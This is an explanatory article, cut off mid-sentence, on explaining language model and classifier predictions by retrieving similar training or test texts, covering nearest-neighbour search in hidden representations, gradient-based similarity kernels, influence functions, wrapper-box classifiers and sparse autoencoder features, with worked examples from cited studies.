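# Explaining language models by similar examples: how training and test texts that a model treats as alike are retrieved and used in audits

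## What it means to explain a prediction by similar examples

Explaining a machine learning model's output by similar examples means showing other texts that the model handles in much the same way. Someone picks an input whose prediction they want to explain (the query), a program searches a collection of texts for those closest to it by some measure computed from the model, and a person reads the query alongside the results. Researchers use the approach on text classifiers, which sort texts into fixed categories, and on generative language models, which write text. Developers use it to find faults in their data. It also interests auditors, who examine a model from outside the developer's team and report on it.

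Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) give an example of what such a reader has to work with in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one query, the first sentence was "A man wearing a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air", and the second stated that a man's feet are not touching the ground. BERT answered contradiction, but the right answer is entailment. One of the four training examples nearest to this query is labeled contradiction and describes a woman in a purple dress and black boots who drinks from a glass bottle, followed by the claim that her bottle is plastic.

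The jumping man and the plastic bottle have little to do with each other. But the other three examples also mention colours (purple shorts, a brown vest, an orange cone), and all four are labelled contradiction. A reader may well conclude that BERT had learned a crude rule linking colour words to contradiction. That is still a guess, because all five texts also describe what somebody is wearing, and the list alone doesn't show whether colour or clothing mattered.

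The training set is the collection of texts from which a model learned, here 1,666 examples of two sentences each. The test set is a separate collection that developers hold back to check the model on texts it has not learned from. The query above came from a validation set, another held-back collection, which is used for tuning. A class label is a text's category, here one of three. Inside the model, each text becomes a representation, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with nearly the same numbers count as near each other. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, about 110 million in this version of BERT, to reduce the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either would change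 the parameters in similar ways.

### The steps every method shares

The methods differ considerably in their mathematics but follow almost the same steps: taking a query, scoring the candidate texts, ranking them, choosing a few, showing each one paired with the query, and drawing a conclusion.

The query includes the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong, because the prediction is what needs explaining. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) makes this part of its definition. A scoring rule then scores each candidate by its closeness to the query. Some rules compare representations, which amounts to a nearest-neighbour search. Others compare gradients, including influence functions, which estimate what a training example contributed to an output.

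Once training examples have been scored, ranking them is easy, but choosing which ones to show is harder because people can read only a handful. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, scored about 86,600 training examples for each query and studied selections of 1 to 25 of them. The obvious rule, taking the highest-scoring examples, tends to select outliers that score highly for almost any query and several examples that repeat one another. Schoenegger and Roth measured how well the gradients of the selected examples could be combined to reproduce the query's gradient, and found that the usual selection rules often did worse than a random draw. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested either the raw scores or the complete system with users, so a fault in the selection step could go unnoticed.

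The conclusion is the reader's own work. No scoring rule returns "this model relies on colour words"; it returns texts.

### Three questions that one list may seem to answer

Hanawa and colleagues phrase the typical explanation as a statement by an image classifier, which labels a picture a cat "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat". The word "because" makes this a causal claim, while "similar" could mean similar to the classifier or to a person. A reader could use the same list of retrieved texts to try to answer any of three questions: which texts the model treats as alike, which training texts caused this output, and which texts a person would call similar. The same texts may answer more than one of these questions, but this isn't guaranteed.

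Which texts a model treats as alike depends on its current training, so it makes little sense to call two texts similar without naming the model. Rajani and colleagues retrained BERT on an enlarged set of 8,330 examples that included versions people had minimally rewritten to flip the label. BERT then classified the jumping man correctly. The nearest examples to that text were now about people who are not sitting, not standing, not dancing or not swimming, all of them entailments. The old examples with the purple clothing were still in the collection, but others were nearer. Part of that shift may be due to the larger choice of candidates.

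Asking whether a training text caused an output means asking whether the model would have answered differently if that text had been missing from its training. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) relates this question to similarity by splitting each of three well-known influence measures into a product. One factor is how similar the training text and the query are for the model. The remaining factors are how strongly the loss reacts to the model's output on each text. By these measures, a training text that the model already fits almost perfectly can therefore be very similar to the query and have almost no influence on it.

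Influence can also be negative, which means that a training example worked against the prediction. One query from the same work is a comment, labelled toxic, that tells somebody they are too lazy to remember anything. A training comment labelled non-toxic jokes about an AI takeover and scolds somebody for being too lazy to fix tags. The influence score between them is −9.2, and the word "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of it. The same training comment scored −3.45 for another toxic query, almost entirely through the word "end". A reader who takes every retrieved text as support for the toxic label would get this comment's effect backwards.

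Influence scores are estimates, and the direct way to check for a cause is to remove texts and train again. Rajani and colleagues did this with the examples that turned up most often as neighbours. Removing the top 10 percent lowered BERT's performance by 4.6 percent on average, against 1.2 percent for removing the same number at random. Raising the share removed to 30 percent lowered performance by a further 6 percent, against 4 percent for random removal. This is decent evidence that frequently retrieved examples matter to the model as a whole. It does not establish that the example about the woman with the bottle caused the mistake about the jumping man, because nobody removed that example alone and checked that prediction.

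People's idea of similarity is looser. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that automatic similarity scores mix closeness of meaning, relatedness of topic, paraphrase and overlap of words. They cite a method that gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a score of 0.76, with the shared content raising the score and the different number lowering it. Whether 0.76 is right depends on whether the reader cares about the number of singers. If the score comes from a general-purpose text-matching model, the list of similar examples shows which texts that model treats as alike. The list may look sensible but hold no information about the classifier under examination.

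Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. For plausibility, Hanawa and colleagues require the top example to have the label the model predicted, since "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" makes no sense to users. If the classifier called the "lazy" query toxic, its non-toxic counterpart fails that requirement, though an auditor might still find that text the most informative on the list.

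### Training examples and test examples

All of the experiments described so far search the training set. The same method works on any texts that can be run through the model, including a test set, but a text that was not used in training cannot have shaped the model's parameters, however close its representation is to the query's. A training example could have shaped them, but its presence in the training set does not show that it did. For example, if the set contains fifty near-copies of a sentence, removing any one of them will probably change nothing.

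Test examples show how the trained model treats texts now, and for some purposes they are better evidence than training examples. Suppose a classifier flags a harmless comment as toxic, and the most similar texts in a held-out test set are also harmless comments that it flagged. The reader has then found a group of similar comments that the classifier gets wrong. The labels on these comments are informative because the classifier wasn't trained on them. Similar training texts could fail to reveal the problem, because the classifier may have learned to label those particular texts correctly.

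Su, Li and Lease (2023) write in *Wrapper Boxes* that example-based explanation is impossible where the training data is private. This is true of explanations that use training examples, but an auditor who can obtain representations or gradients from the model can still find which texts in their own collection it treats as alike. However, outsiders often do not know what a large generative model was trained on, so they cannot be certain that a supposedly new text was held out of training.

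### Retrieved examples and highlighted words

The more familiar way to explain a text classifier's output is to mark the words in the input that mattered most. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides explanation methods mainly by whether they look for the responsible part of the input or the responsible training examples. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) is a small comparison of highlighting methods on one sentiment classifier. One of those methods marked "wonderful" and "engaging" in a positive film review, as one would hope. The paper describes example-based explanation as less common in routine work.

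Highlighting marks words within a single text, but it doesn't show what the model associates with them or whether the association extends to other texts. Retrieved examples show a pattern across texts and leave the reader to guess which shared feature is responsible. Rajani and colleagues therefore used both. They ran LIME on the query about the jumping man. This method alters words in the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. It gave high weight to the colour words, which supports colour over clothing as the explanation of BERT's error.

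BERT correctly classified a second query as neutral, but switched to contradiction after training on the enlarged set. All four of the query's new neighbours had "not" in their second sentence, and three of them were labelled contradiction, which suggested that the word had contributed to the switch. Other checks supported this. LIME gave "not" the greatest weight, the word occurred in roughly 37 percent of the original training examples and 60 percent of the enlarged set, and BERT's accuracy on entailments containing a negation had dropped by 10 percent.

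One could also highlight the words that make two texts similar, but methods built for a single input don't work for this. Opitz and colleagues explain that a similarity score depends on how the two texts interact, so an explanation has to score pairs of words, one from each text. The word-by-word breakdown of the "lazy" comments is a simple version of this, limited mostly to words that both comments contain.

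### Origins in case-based explanation

The idea is older than language models. Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. Its advocates thought this made its answers easier to explain. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quote David Leake, who wrote in 1996 that neural networks could not explain their decisions, whereas a case-based system could show users the actual earlier cases.

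Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, extended that advantage to neural networks and decision trees. With medicine in mind, they used the trained model as a measure of distance to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how the method was applied to a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It compared patients by their representations, meaning the activity of the network's hidden layer. Rajani's group ran essentially the same search on BERT two decades later. The 1999 work reported neither detailed results nor trials with users.

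A South Korean group published a similar proposal in the same year, pairing a network that made the predictions with a case search that explained them. The group weighted the inputs in the search by, for instance, setting each one to zero and recording how much the prediction changed. An Irish group took up the idea in the mid-2000s. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) reported that simply supplying the nearest neighbour had shortcomings. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results and, among the papers they examined, found fewer than five that adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

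A case-based system uses the case it retrieves to produce its answer. With a neural network, the program looks for a similar case after the network has answered, and that case may have played no part in the answer. Su and colleagues keep the network's representations but make the prediction with a simple classifier, such as a vote among the nearest training examples, so that the retrieved examples again determine the answer. However, the classifier's answer can differ from the network's, and the examples are a faithful explanation only of the classifier's.

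## Finding neighbours in the model's internal representations

The search that Caruana's group ran on a medical network in 1999 carries over to language models with few changes. It uses only the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text, so it needs no gradients or retraining. A language model computes many such numbers, and the choice of which to keep strongly affects which texts the search retrieves.

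### The procedure and its cost

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every token. The version of BERT that Rajani and colleagues used has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a 20-token sentence yields 240 vectors.

A program first runs every candidate text through the model once, takes the vectors from one chosen layer and reduces them to a single vector per text, a step called pooling. It stores these vectors and reuses them for every query. For each query, it computes a vector in the same way, measures its distance to every stored vector and returns the k closest texts, where the user chooses k.

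Two measures are common. For a query vector q and a candidate vector x with m entries each, the Euclidean distance is

d(q, x) = √((q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (qₘ − xₘ)²)

and the cosine similarity is

cos(q, x) = (q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₘxₘ) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖),

where ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine compares only the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths, which can reverse a ranking. Take the query (1, 1) and the candidates (3, 3) and (1, 0). By cosine, (3, 3) is a perfect match at 1.00, while (1, 0) scores 0.71. By Euclidean distance (1, 0) is nearer, at 1.00 against 2.83. Scaling every vector to length one removes the disagreement, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(q, x).

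Rajani's group used Euclidean distance after standardising the vectors. For each of the 768 entries, they subtracted that entry's mean over the training set and divided by its standard deviation. Without this step, a few entries that vary widely can almost entirely determine the ranking.

Running the candidates through the model takes most of the computation. The stored vectors for the 1,666 training examples in the colour-word experiment take up about 5 megabytes. Rajani and colleagues reported that their search was roughly 300 times as fast as influence functions on sets of fewer than 2,000 examples, and that the gap was wider on larger sets. They used FAISS, a software library that speeds up the lookup and saves memory, on the larger sets.

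Storing vectors for all of a large generative model's training text can take a lot of space. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model designed so that users can trace an output to words in the prompt, to named concepts and to similar training data. Its main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens. Cutting a corpus of that size into 500-token passages would give 2.4 billion vectors, which would fill about 39 terabytes at 4,096 numbers per vector and four bytes per number. If the developer trains the model further, the stored vectors go out of date, and the developer has to run the whole corpus through the model again to replace them.

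### Which layer and which tokens

Vectors from the early layers stay fairly close to the words themselves, and those from the late layers are closer to the model's output. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text. When developers fine-tune BERT as a classifier (train it further on one task), the part that outputs the label normally uses only the marker's vector from the last layer. Texts with similar marker vectors therefore give that part similar input, which is a good reason to search for neighbours there.

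Rajani and colleagues also tried averaging over all tokens, taking the maximum over all tokens, and using layers that earlier work had found best at capturing meaning, but the marker in the last layer did better than these. They judged each option by how much the neighbours improved BERT's accuracy, so the result doesn't show which vectors give a human reader the most informative list.

Su and colleagues instead used the vectors from the layer just before the output and averaged them over tokens. In a text of 300 tokens, the vector of a single colour word makes up one three-hundredth of the average, though the word's real weight is somewhat larger because it also affects the vectors of other tokens. Averaging is therefore better for comparing the overall meaning of texts than for finding a cue in a single word. Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens keeps a large value wherever in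 the text it occurs, but two long texts may then look alike because of one passing phrase in each.

Most generative models have no marker that sums up the text. In the usual design, the vector of each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole text. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested both of the obvious options. If h₁ to h_T are the final-layer vectors of a text with T tokens, then

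last token: r(x) = h_T

average: r(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.

The model predicts the next token from h_T, so this vector probably reflects what should follow more than what the text was about ten lines earlier. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused a request might start with the vector at the end of the request, just before the refusal begins. The average is the more natural choice for finding documents on the same subject.

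### The model's own vectors or those of an embedding model

An embedding model is a separate model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Anyone can run one without access to the classifier being examined. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, show how much an embedding model's neighbours can differ from the classifier's own. To measure how much the test sets of eleven English datasets repeat the training sets, they found the nearest training text to each test text by cosine similarity. For the eight classification datasets, they used the label of that training text as a prediction.

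They did this with SimCSE, a general embedding model, and with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, before and after fine-tuning on the task. The table gives the percentage of test texts whose copied label was correct, and the last column gives the fine-tuned model's own accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Random guess | SimCSE | RoBERTa before fine-tuning | RoBERTa after fine-tuning | Accuracy of the fine-tuned model |
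| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 25.7 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| IMDb (positive or negative film review) | 50.2 | 72.8 | 64.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| MNLI (entailment, contradiction or neutral) | 33.2 | 45.9 | 37.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| ANLI (the same, with examples written to fool models) | 33.9 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| WinoGrande (which of two options fills a gap) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 78.4 |

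On MNLI, copying the nearest neighbour's label gives the right answer less than half the time with a general embedding, but works almost as well as the classifier with the fine-tuned vectors. Fine-tuning evidently moves texts with the same label closer together. On AG News, the label is the topic, so a general embedding is already nearly good enough.

General and fine-tuned vectors also retrieve very different neighbours. One MNLI query describes dances that recall ancient courtship rituals, followed by the claim that the dances have equal numbers of men and women. SimCSE retrieved a passage about the kathakali dances of Kerala, in which men play both male and female parts. The fine-tuned model's nearest neighbour is about hotels with views of the Himalayas, followed by the claim that all of them have an indoor heated pool. The topics differ, but both claims add a detail that the text before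 them neither confirms nor rules out, which is what a classifier has to notice to answer "neutral". Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned vectors bring together texts that call for the same kind of reasoning. On MNLI, the average word overlap between a test text and its neighbour was 0.34 with general vectors and 0.12 with fine-tuned ones.

The hotel examples are better evidence for someone examining a classifier, although the dance examples are a more plausible explanation. The hotel examples are also harder to use, because if most neighbours share the query's label and little else, the list mainly confirms which label the classifier leans towards, and the reader has to work hard to find out why.

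On WinoGrande, the fine-tuned model gets 78 percent right, but the nearest neighbours predict the label no better than chance. The label records only which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, and sentences that are otherwise alike can need different options. Even so, the average cosine between a test text and its five nearest training texts was 0.88 in the fine-tuned vectors. Across all eleven datasets, that average ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a cosine of 0.9 without knowing what is usual for that model and dataset.

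General embeddings can still help find difficult queries. On AG News, RoBERTa correctly classified 98.4 percent of the test texts whose SimCSE neighbour had the same label and 69.5 percent of the others. On IMDb, the figures were 96.9 and 90.2 percent. Kambhatla and colleagues also read 100 test texts whose label differed from their neighbour's and found that in most cases one of the two labels was ambiguous or wrong.

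### What neighbours revealed about BERT and its data

In 2020, Rajani and colleagues used the fine-tuned vectors to show that BERT relied on colour words and "not", to find mislabelled training examples, and to correct the model's predictions.

To test whether the method could find mislabelled examples, they deliberately gave a wrong label to 10 percent of the 1,666 training examples and trained BERT on the result. For each text in a held-out set, they found the nearest training example and marked it as suspect if its label differed from BERT's prediction for the text. Of the marked examples, 84 percent were mislabelled (the precision), and these made up 73 percent of all the wrong labels (the recall). That works out to about 145 marked examples, of which about 120 were mislabelled. The usual alternative, checking training examples in order of their loss, required going through about 65 percent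 of the training set, or more than 1,000 examples, to find as many.

This is a strong result for such a simple method. Still, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because annotators tend to repeat the same mistake, and a model that has learned the mistake will predict the same wrong label. For the enlarged training set, whose errors were real, the researchers printed a sample of eight suspected labelling errors and noted that some of the labels were correct. One example that was surely mislabelled pairs "A person uses their laptop" with the claim that a person uses his laptop in his car, and is labelled entailment.

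To correct predictions, they let the neighbours vote whenever the model was unsure. Each of the k nearest training examples got a weight

w(x) = exp(−d(q, x)² / T) / (the sum of the same expression over all k neighbours),

where T is a setting that controls how much the closest examples dominate. The label with the largest total weight replaced the model's answer if the model's own confidence was below a threshold.

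The gains were mostly small. With 16 neighbours, BERT's accuracy on the original inference data went from 75.7 to 75.8 percent, and RoBERTa's stayed at 82.8. The largest improvement was on ANLI with 64 neighbours, where RoBERTa rose from 44.4 to 47.9 percent and BERT from 47.2 to 48.5. On HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shallow rules, BERT stayed at 52.4 percent. Its accuracy did rise from 18.2 to 24.6 percent on one group of hard HANS cases, in which the right answer is "not entailed" although the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first. Since the HANS total didn't change, the vote must have turned about as many correct answers into wrong ones elsewhere in the test set.

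### Wrapper boxes

Neighbours can also determine every prediction, instead of only overriding the model when its confidence is low. Su and colleagues apply this idea in wrapper boxes, which are simple classifiers that take a fine-tuned network's vectors as input. In the nearest-neighbour version, the prediction is the majority label among the five training examples closest to the query by Euclidean distance, and those five examples are the explanation. In the decision-tree version, a series of yes-or-no tests on the vector's entries sorts the query into a group of training examples, and the majority label in that group is the prediction.

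They tried this on the vectors of three networks, BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large. The tasks were detecting toxic statements, with 9,900 labelled texts, and natural language inference, with about 569,000 sentence pairs. The nearest-neighbour wrapper's accuracy was between 0.8 percentage points below and 1.0 above that of the networks. With DeBERTa it scored 83.7 percent on toxicity against the network's 82.8, and 91.0 on inference against 91.8. The decision tree's accuracy was between 0.9 points below and 0.3 above that of the networks.

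With DeBERTa's vectors, the network caught 73.9 percent of toxic texts, the nearest-neighbour wrapper 68.3 percent and the tree 62.1 percent. Both wrappers made up for this in accuracy by flagging fewer harmless texts, so accuracy alone does not show the drop, which would matter to an auditor. The appendix tests 36 comparisons per task for significance (three networks, three kinds of wrapper and four measures), and 7 on toxicity and 13 on inference fall below the usual 5 percent threshold. The paper's summary gives lower proportions because it counts 48 comparisons per task.

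Similar accuracies also do not show that the wrapper and the network give the same answer to the same text. Su and colleagues report no rate of agreement. On a task with two labels, two classifiers that each get 83 percent right would disagree on 34 percent of the texts if they never made the same mistake. The true figure is probably far lower because both work from the same vectors, but a person examining a particular query needs to know whether the answers match on that query.

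Su's group say they don't try to approximate the network, so the examples explain only the wrapper. Their proposal suits a developer willing to deploy the wrapper in place of the network, but it is less useful to an auditor examining a network already in use. Even when the wrapper and the network give the same answer, the network may have reached it from the vector in a different way.

The explanation can also mislead readers who see only part of it. One query stated that government should not provide services to people who cannot help themselves. The dataset labels this statement harmful, but the nearest-neighbour wrapper classified it as benign. Its closest training example, a very similar statement about what society owes to people who cannot provide for themselves, is also labelled harmful, but the overall vote of the five neighbours was benign. A reader who saw only the closest example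 could not have made sense of the answer.

To measure how many training examples had to be removed to change an answer, Su's group also removed the nearest examples that supported the prediction, one at a time, until the majority label among the five nearest remaining examples changed. This worked for every test text, but on the toxicity task it took a median of 211 removals from a training set of 6,980. The five displayed examples produce the answer, but if they were removed, hundreds of others could produce the same one. The network's vectors stayed fixed throughout, so the removed texts still influenced them.

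The benefit is less clear for larger language models. The group took vectors from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the wrappers with the same models answering from a prompt without examples. On toxicity, Llama 2 scored 61.2 percent from the prompt and 82.0 with the nearest-neighbour wrapper. But the wrapper had learned from thousands of labelled texts, none of which were in the prompt, so most of the gain may come from the labels. The plain averaged vectors also sometimes worked badly, so the researchers had to train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the vectors and search among its outputs instead. With two classes, the output is effectively a single score, so the nearest neighbours are the texts with almost the same toxicity score, whatever they are about.

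### Neighbours in large generative models

A generative model has no small set of labels for fine-tuning to group texts by, so which texts count as close depends even more on the method. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 ways of scoring training texts on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five collections of instructions, questions and answers. The scoring methods used internal vectors, separate embedding models, word overlap or gradients.

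One test picks two training texts at random and measures how often one method's scores predict which of the two another method ranks higher for the same query. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently scored above 75 percent. Among pairs from different families, only word overlap paired with embedding models exceeded 65 percent. An auditor who cannot access a model's internal vectors and uses an embedding model instead should therefore expect a substantially different list of neighbours.

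They also compared the neighbours by hand in 60 cases for the fine-tuned versions of one model, Olmo 3. Refusals of unsafe requests often appeared next to answers about when a model's knowledge ends. The topics differ, but in both the model answers from fixed instructions about itself instead of solving a task. Internal vectors, gradients and one of the embedding models all grouped them this way. Word overlap often gave poor matches because stock phrases recur across the prompts.

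Closeness in this sense does not prove influence. *LoRIF* (2026) compares neighbours in the hidden states with texts selected by LoGRA, a gradient method. A language model rated the neighbours as more relevant to the query. The researchers then trained the examined model for one more step on the retrieved texts and measured whether the query's answer became more probable. On this test, the neighbours did much worse than the texts selected by gradient methods. A single extra step is only a stand-in for the original training, but the result counts against the claim of Rajani and colleagues that nearest neighbours identify the examples "responsible for a model's predictions".

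*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, a method that aims to keep the speed of a vector search while training the vectors so that their similarity reflects the influence of training examples. AirRep also learns how to pool several examples into one vector to score them as a group. Because of this training, the search finds texts with similar predicted effects, and the examined model's own vectors for those texts may be far apart.

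### Retrieval by sparse autoencoder features

None of these vectors tells a reader what two texts have in common. The 768 entries of a BERT vector have no names, which is why the jumping man's neighbours left open whether colour or clothing mattered. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to supply the names. It turns a token's vector h into a much longer list of features

a = σ(W h + b),

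where W and b are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that sets many of the results to zero. A second set of learned numbers has to rebuild h from a. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once, and under that pressure single features tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Of these features, 61,521 had short descriptions. For each text, they kept the highest value each feature reached on any token (max pooling). To compare two texts, they divided the number of features present in both by the number present in either. The shared features give a readable list of what the texts have in common, insofar as the descriptions are accurate.

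A user can also compare texts using only the features of interest. Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or travel times. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". An embedding model that accepts instructions still grouped the solutions by subject when told to look at reasoning style.

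The same features allow a search by description. The program picks the features whose descriptions fit a phrase and ranks the texts by a weighted sum of those features' values. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search with an ordinary embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the feature search returned a text that repeats the same French words. On six collections of 10,000 texts each, the feature search generally matched or beat the alternatives when a language model rated relevance. It did best on texts that resemble the autoencoder's training data, such as chat responses.

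For an audit, the main weakness is that the features come from Llama 3.3, whichever model is under examination. They show what Llama represents in a text, but the examined model may respond to something else. An auditor with access to that model's hidden states could train an autoencoder on them, though this would be expensive. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the features are not optimised for measuring similarity. A plain count of shared features gives trivial features the same weight as important ones.

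In one case, the researchers avoided the first problem by testing the model directly. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. Those answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and ran Tulu 3 on them. It produced the phrase most readily for problems with several parts and a named character, sometimes including programming problems of that kind. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a differently tuned version of the same base model, never produced it.

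## Measuring similarity with gradients and influence functions

Gradient-based methods count two texts as similar if training the model on one would also change its output for the other. This avoids two problems with nearest-neighbour search, which gives every entry of a vector the same weight, even entries that don't affect the model's output, and requires someone to choose which layer the vectors come from.

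### A similarity that uses no label

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, turned this idea into a formula while trying to explain an odd result. They had trained a network to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings, using training maps that were themselves misaligned. After three rounds of training and correcting the maps, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They suspected that the errors averaged out over photographs that the network treated as alike, so they needed a way to measure that similarity.

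Take a model with one output f(x), such as a toxicity score for the text x. Its output gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much that score would change for a small change in each parameter. The smallest change to the parameters that raises f(x) by a small amount ε is

δθ = ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The same change also affects other texts. For a text x′, the output changes by approximately

∇f(x′) · δθ = ε × (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

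The factor after ε is the influence of x on x′. If it is 0, training can move the output for x without affecting x′. If it is 1, both outputs move by the same amount. The factor depends on the order of the two texts, because only the gradient of x appears in the denominator. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a symmetric version that always lies between −1 and 1:

k(x, x′) = (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖).

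Mathematicians call a similarity function of this kind a kernel. This one doesn't use labels or a loss, so an auditor can compute it for unlabelled texts, including ones the auditor has just written. Training labels affect it only through the model's parameters, so correcting a wrong label in the collection doesn't change it unless the developer retrains the model.

Charpiat and colleagues deliberately left out the loss because a score based on it depends on the training criterion as well as on the network. If some training labels are wrong, the loss gradients of a trained network also point in more or less random directions, determined by the errors the network could not fit.

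### What a similarity of 1 guarantees

If k(x, x′) = 1, the model gives both texts the same output. This is easiest to see when the last layer computes f(x) = w · a(x) + b, where a(x) is the vector that enters the layer and w and b are parameters. The gradient of the output with respect to w is then a(x), and the gradient with respect to b is 1. A cosine of 1 means that one text's full gradient is a positive multiple of the other's. Since both gradients have a 1 in the entry for b, they must be identical, so a(x) = a(x′) and the outputs are equal.

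The proof by Charpiat and colleagues also covers a last layer followed by a standard function such as a sigmoid. It assumes that the model has a single output and that its last layer shares no parameters with the rest of the network. It also needs the bias term b. In a purely linear model without b, texts with the final vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a similarity of 1 but different outputs. Generative models apply their last layer at every token and have one output for each token in their vocabulary, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

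For values just below 1, the outputs can differ by at most

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √2 × C × √(1 − k(x, x′)),

where C is a constant that depends on the network. At a similarity of 0.99 the limit is 0.14 C, and at 0.9 it is already 0.45 C. Without an estimate of C, a reader can't turn a similarity of 0.9 into a statement about how close two toxicity scores are.

The same score for two texts also doesn't guarantee that the model treats them as alike, because it can reach that score for different reasons. Comparing outputs alone would therefore be a poor measure of similarity.

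### How the kernel relates to hidden vectors

The kernel and the representations of the previous section are closely connected. In a simple network, each entry of the output gradient is the product of two numbers: the activity that enters a neuron and the effect of that neuron on the output. The dot product of two output gradients therefore equals

λ₁a₁(x)a₁(x′) + λ₂a₂(x)a₂(x′) + …,

with one term for every activity aᵢ in every layer. The weight λᵢ is large when that activity matters to the output for both texts. An ordinary dot product of hidden vectors has the same form, but it uses one layer and sets every weight to 1.

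Gradients carry less detail when a network reuses parameters. A language model applies the same weights at each token, so its gradient for a text sums the contributions from all positions. Two texts can therefore have similar gradients even if their individual tokens differ. Summing makes it easier to compare texts of different lengths, but a high similarity does not show where in each text the common feature occurs.

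A classifier with d classes has d outputs, so the kernel is a d-by-d table of dot products. Charpiat and colleagues normalise the table and average its diagonal to get one number. When there are many classes, they suggest treating the task as the correct class against all others, which takes less compute but makes the measure depend on the label again.

They also used the kernel to count x's neighbours by summing k(x, x′) over the whole dataset. If the total is very low, the network could have learned any label for x without affecting its other outputs, and it may have memorised the given label. If the total is high and the neighbours are varied, the network may be failing to tell them apart. The count needs only two passes over the data. The first sums all the normalised gradients, and the second takes the dot product of each text's gradient with that sum.

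The evidence that the kernel retrieves sensible neighbours comes from a few satellite images. For a suburban scene, most of the nearest images showed the same kinds of houses and trees, but some showed large buildings and had no similarity that the researchers could see. They tested the method on images and a toy problem, but not on text.

### Scores that use the label

Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, show exactly where the label comes in. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ splits into two parts:

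∇ℓ(x, y) = ℓ′(f(x), y) × ∇f(x).

The loss gradient is the output gradient ∇f(x) multiplied by ℓ′, the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Only ℓ′ depends on the label y. For a toxicity classifier with the usual logistic loss, ℓ′ = p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "toxic" and y is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for benign ones. ℓ′ is close to zero for texts that the classifier fits well, so loss gradients shrink as training succeeds, but output gradients don't necessarily shrink.

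Write g(z) for the loss gradient of a labelled training text z, and g(q) for that of the query with the label the model predicted. A small training step on z changes the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate. The query's loss then changes by approximately −η g(q) · g(z). The gradient dot product

g(q) · g(z)

therefore estimates how much one more training step on z would reduce the query's loss. A negative value means that the step would make the predicted label less likely. The gradient cosine divides this by the lengths of both gradients and so compares only the directions in which the two texts would move the parameters.

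When a classifier has one output and two labels, the gradient cosine is just the label-free similarity with a sign attached. The sign is positive if the two labels match and negative if they differ. With more classes the label has a more gradual effect. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues derive

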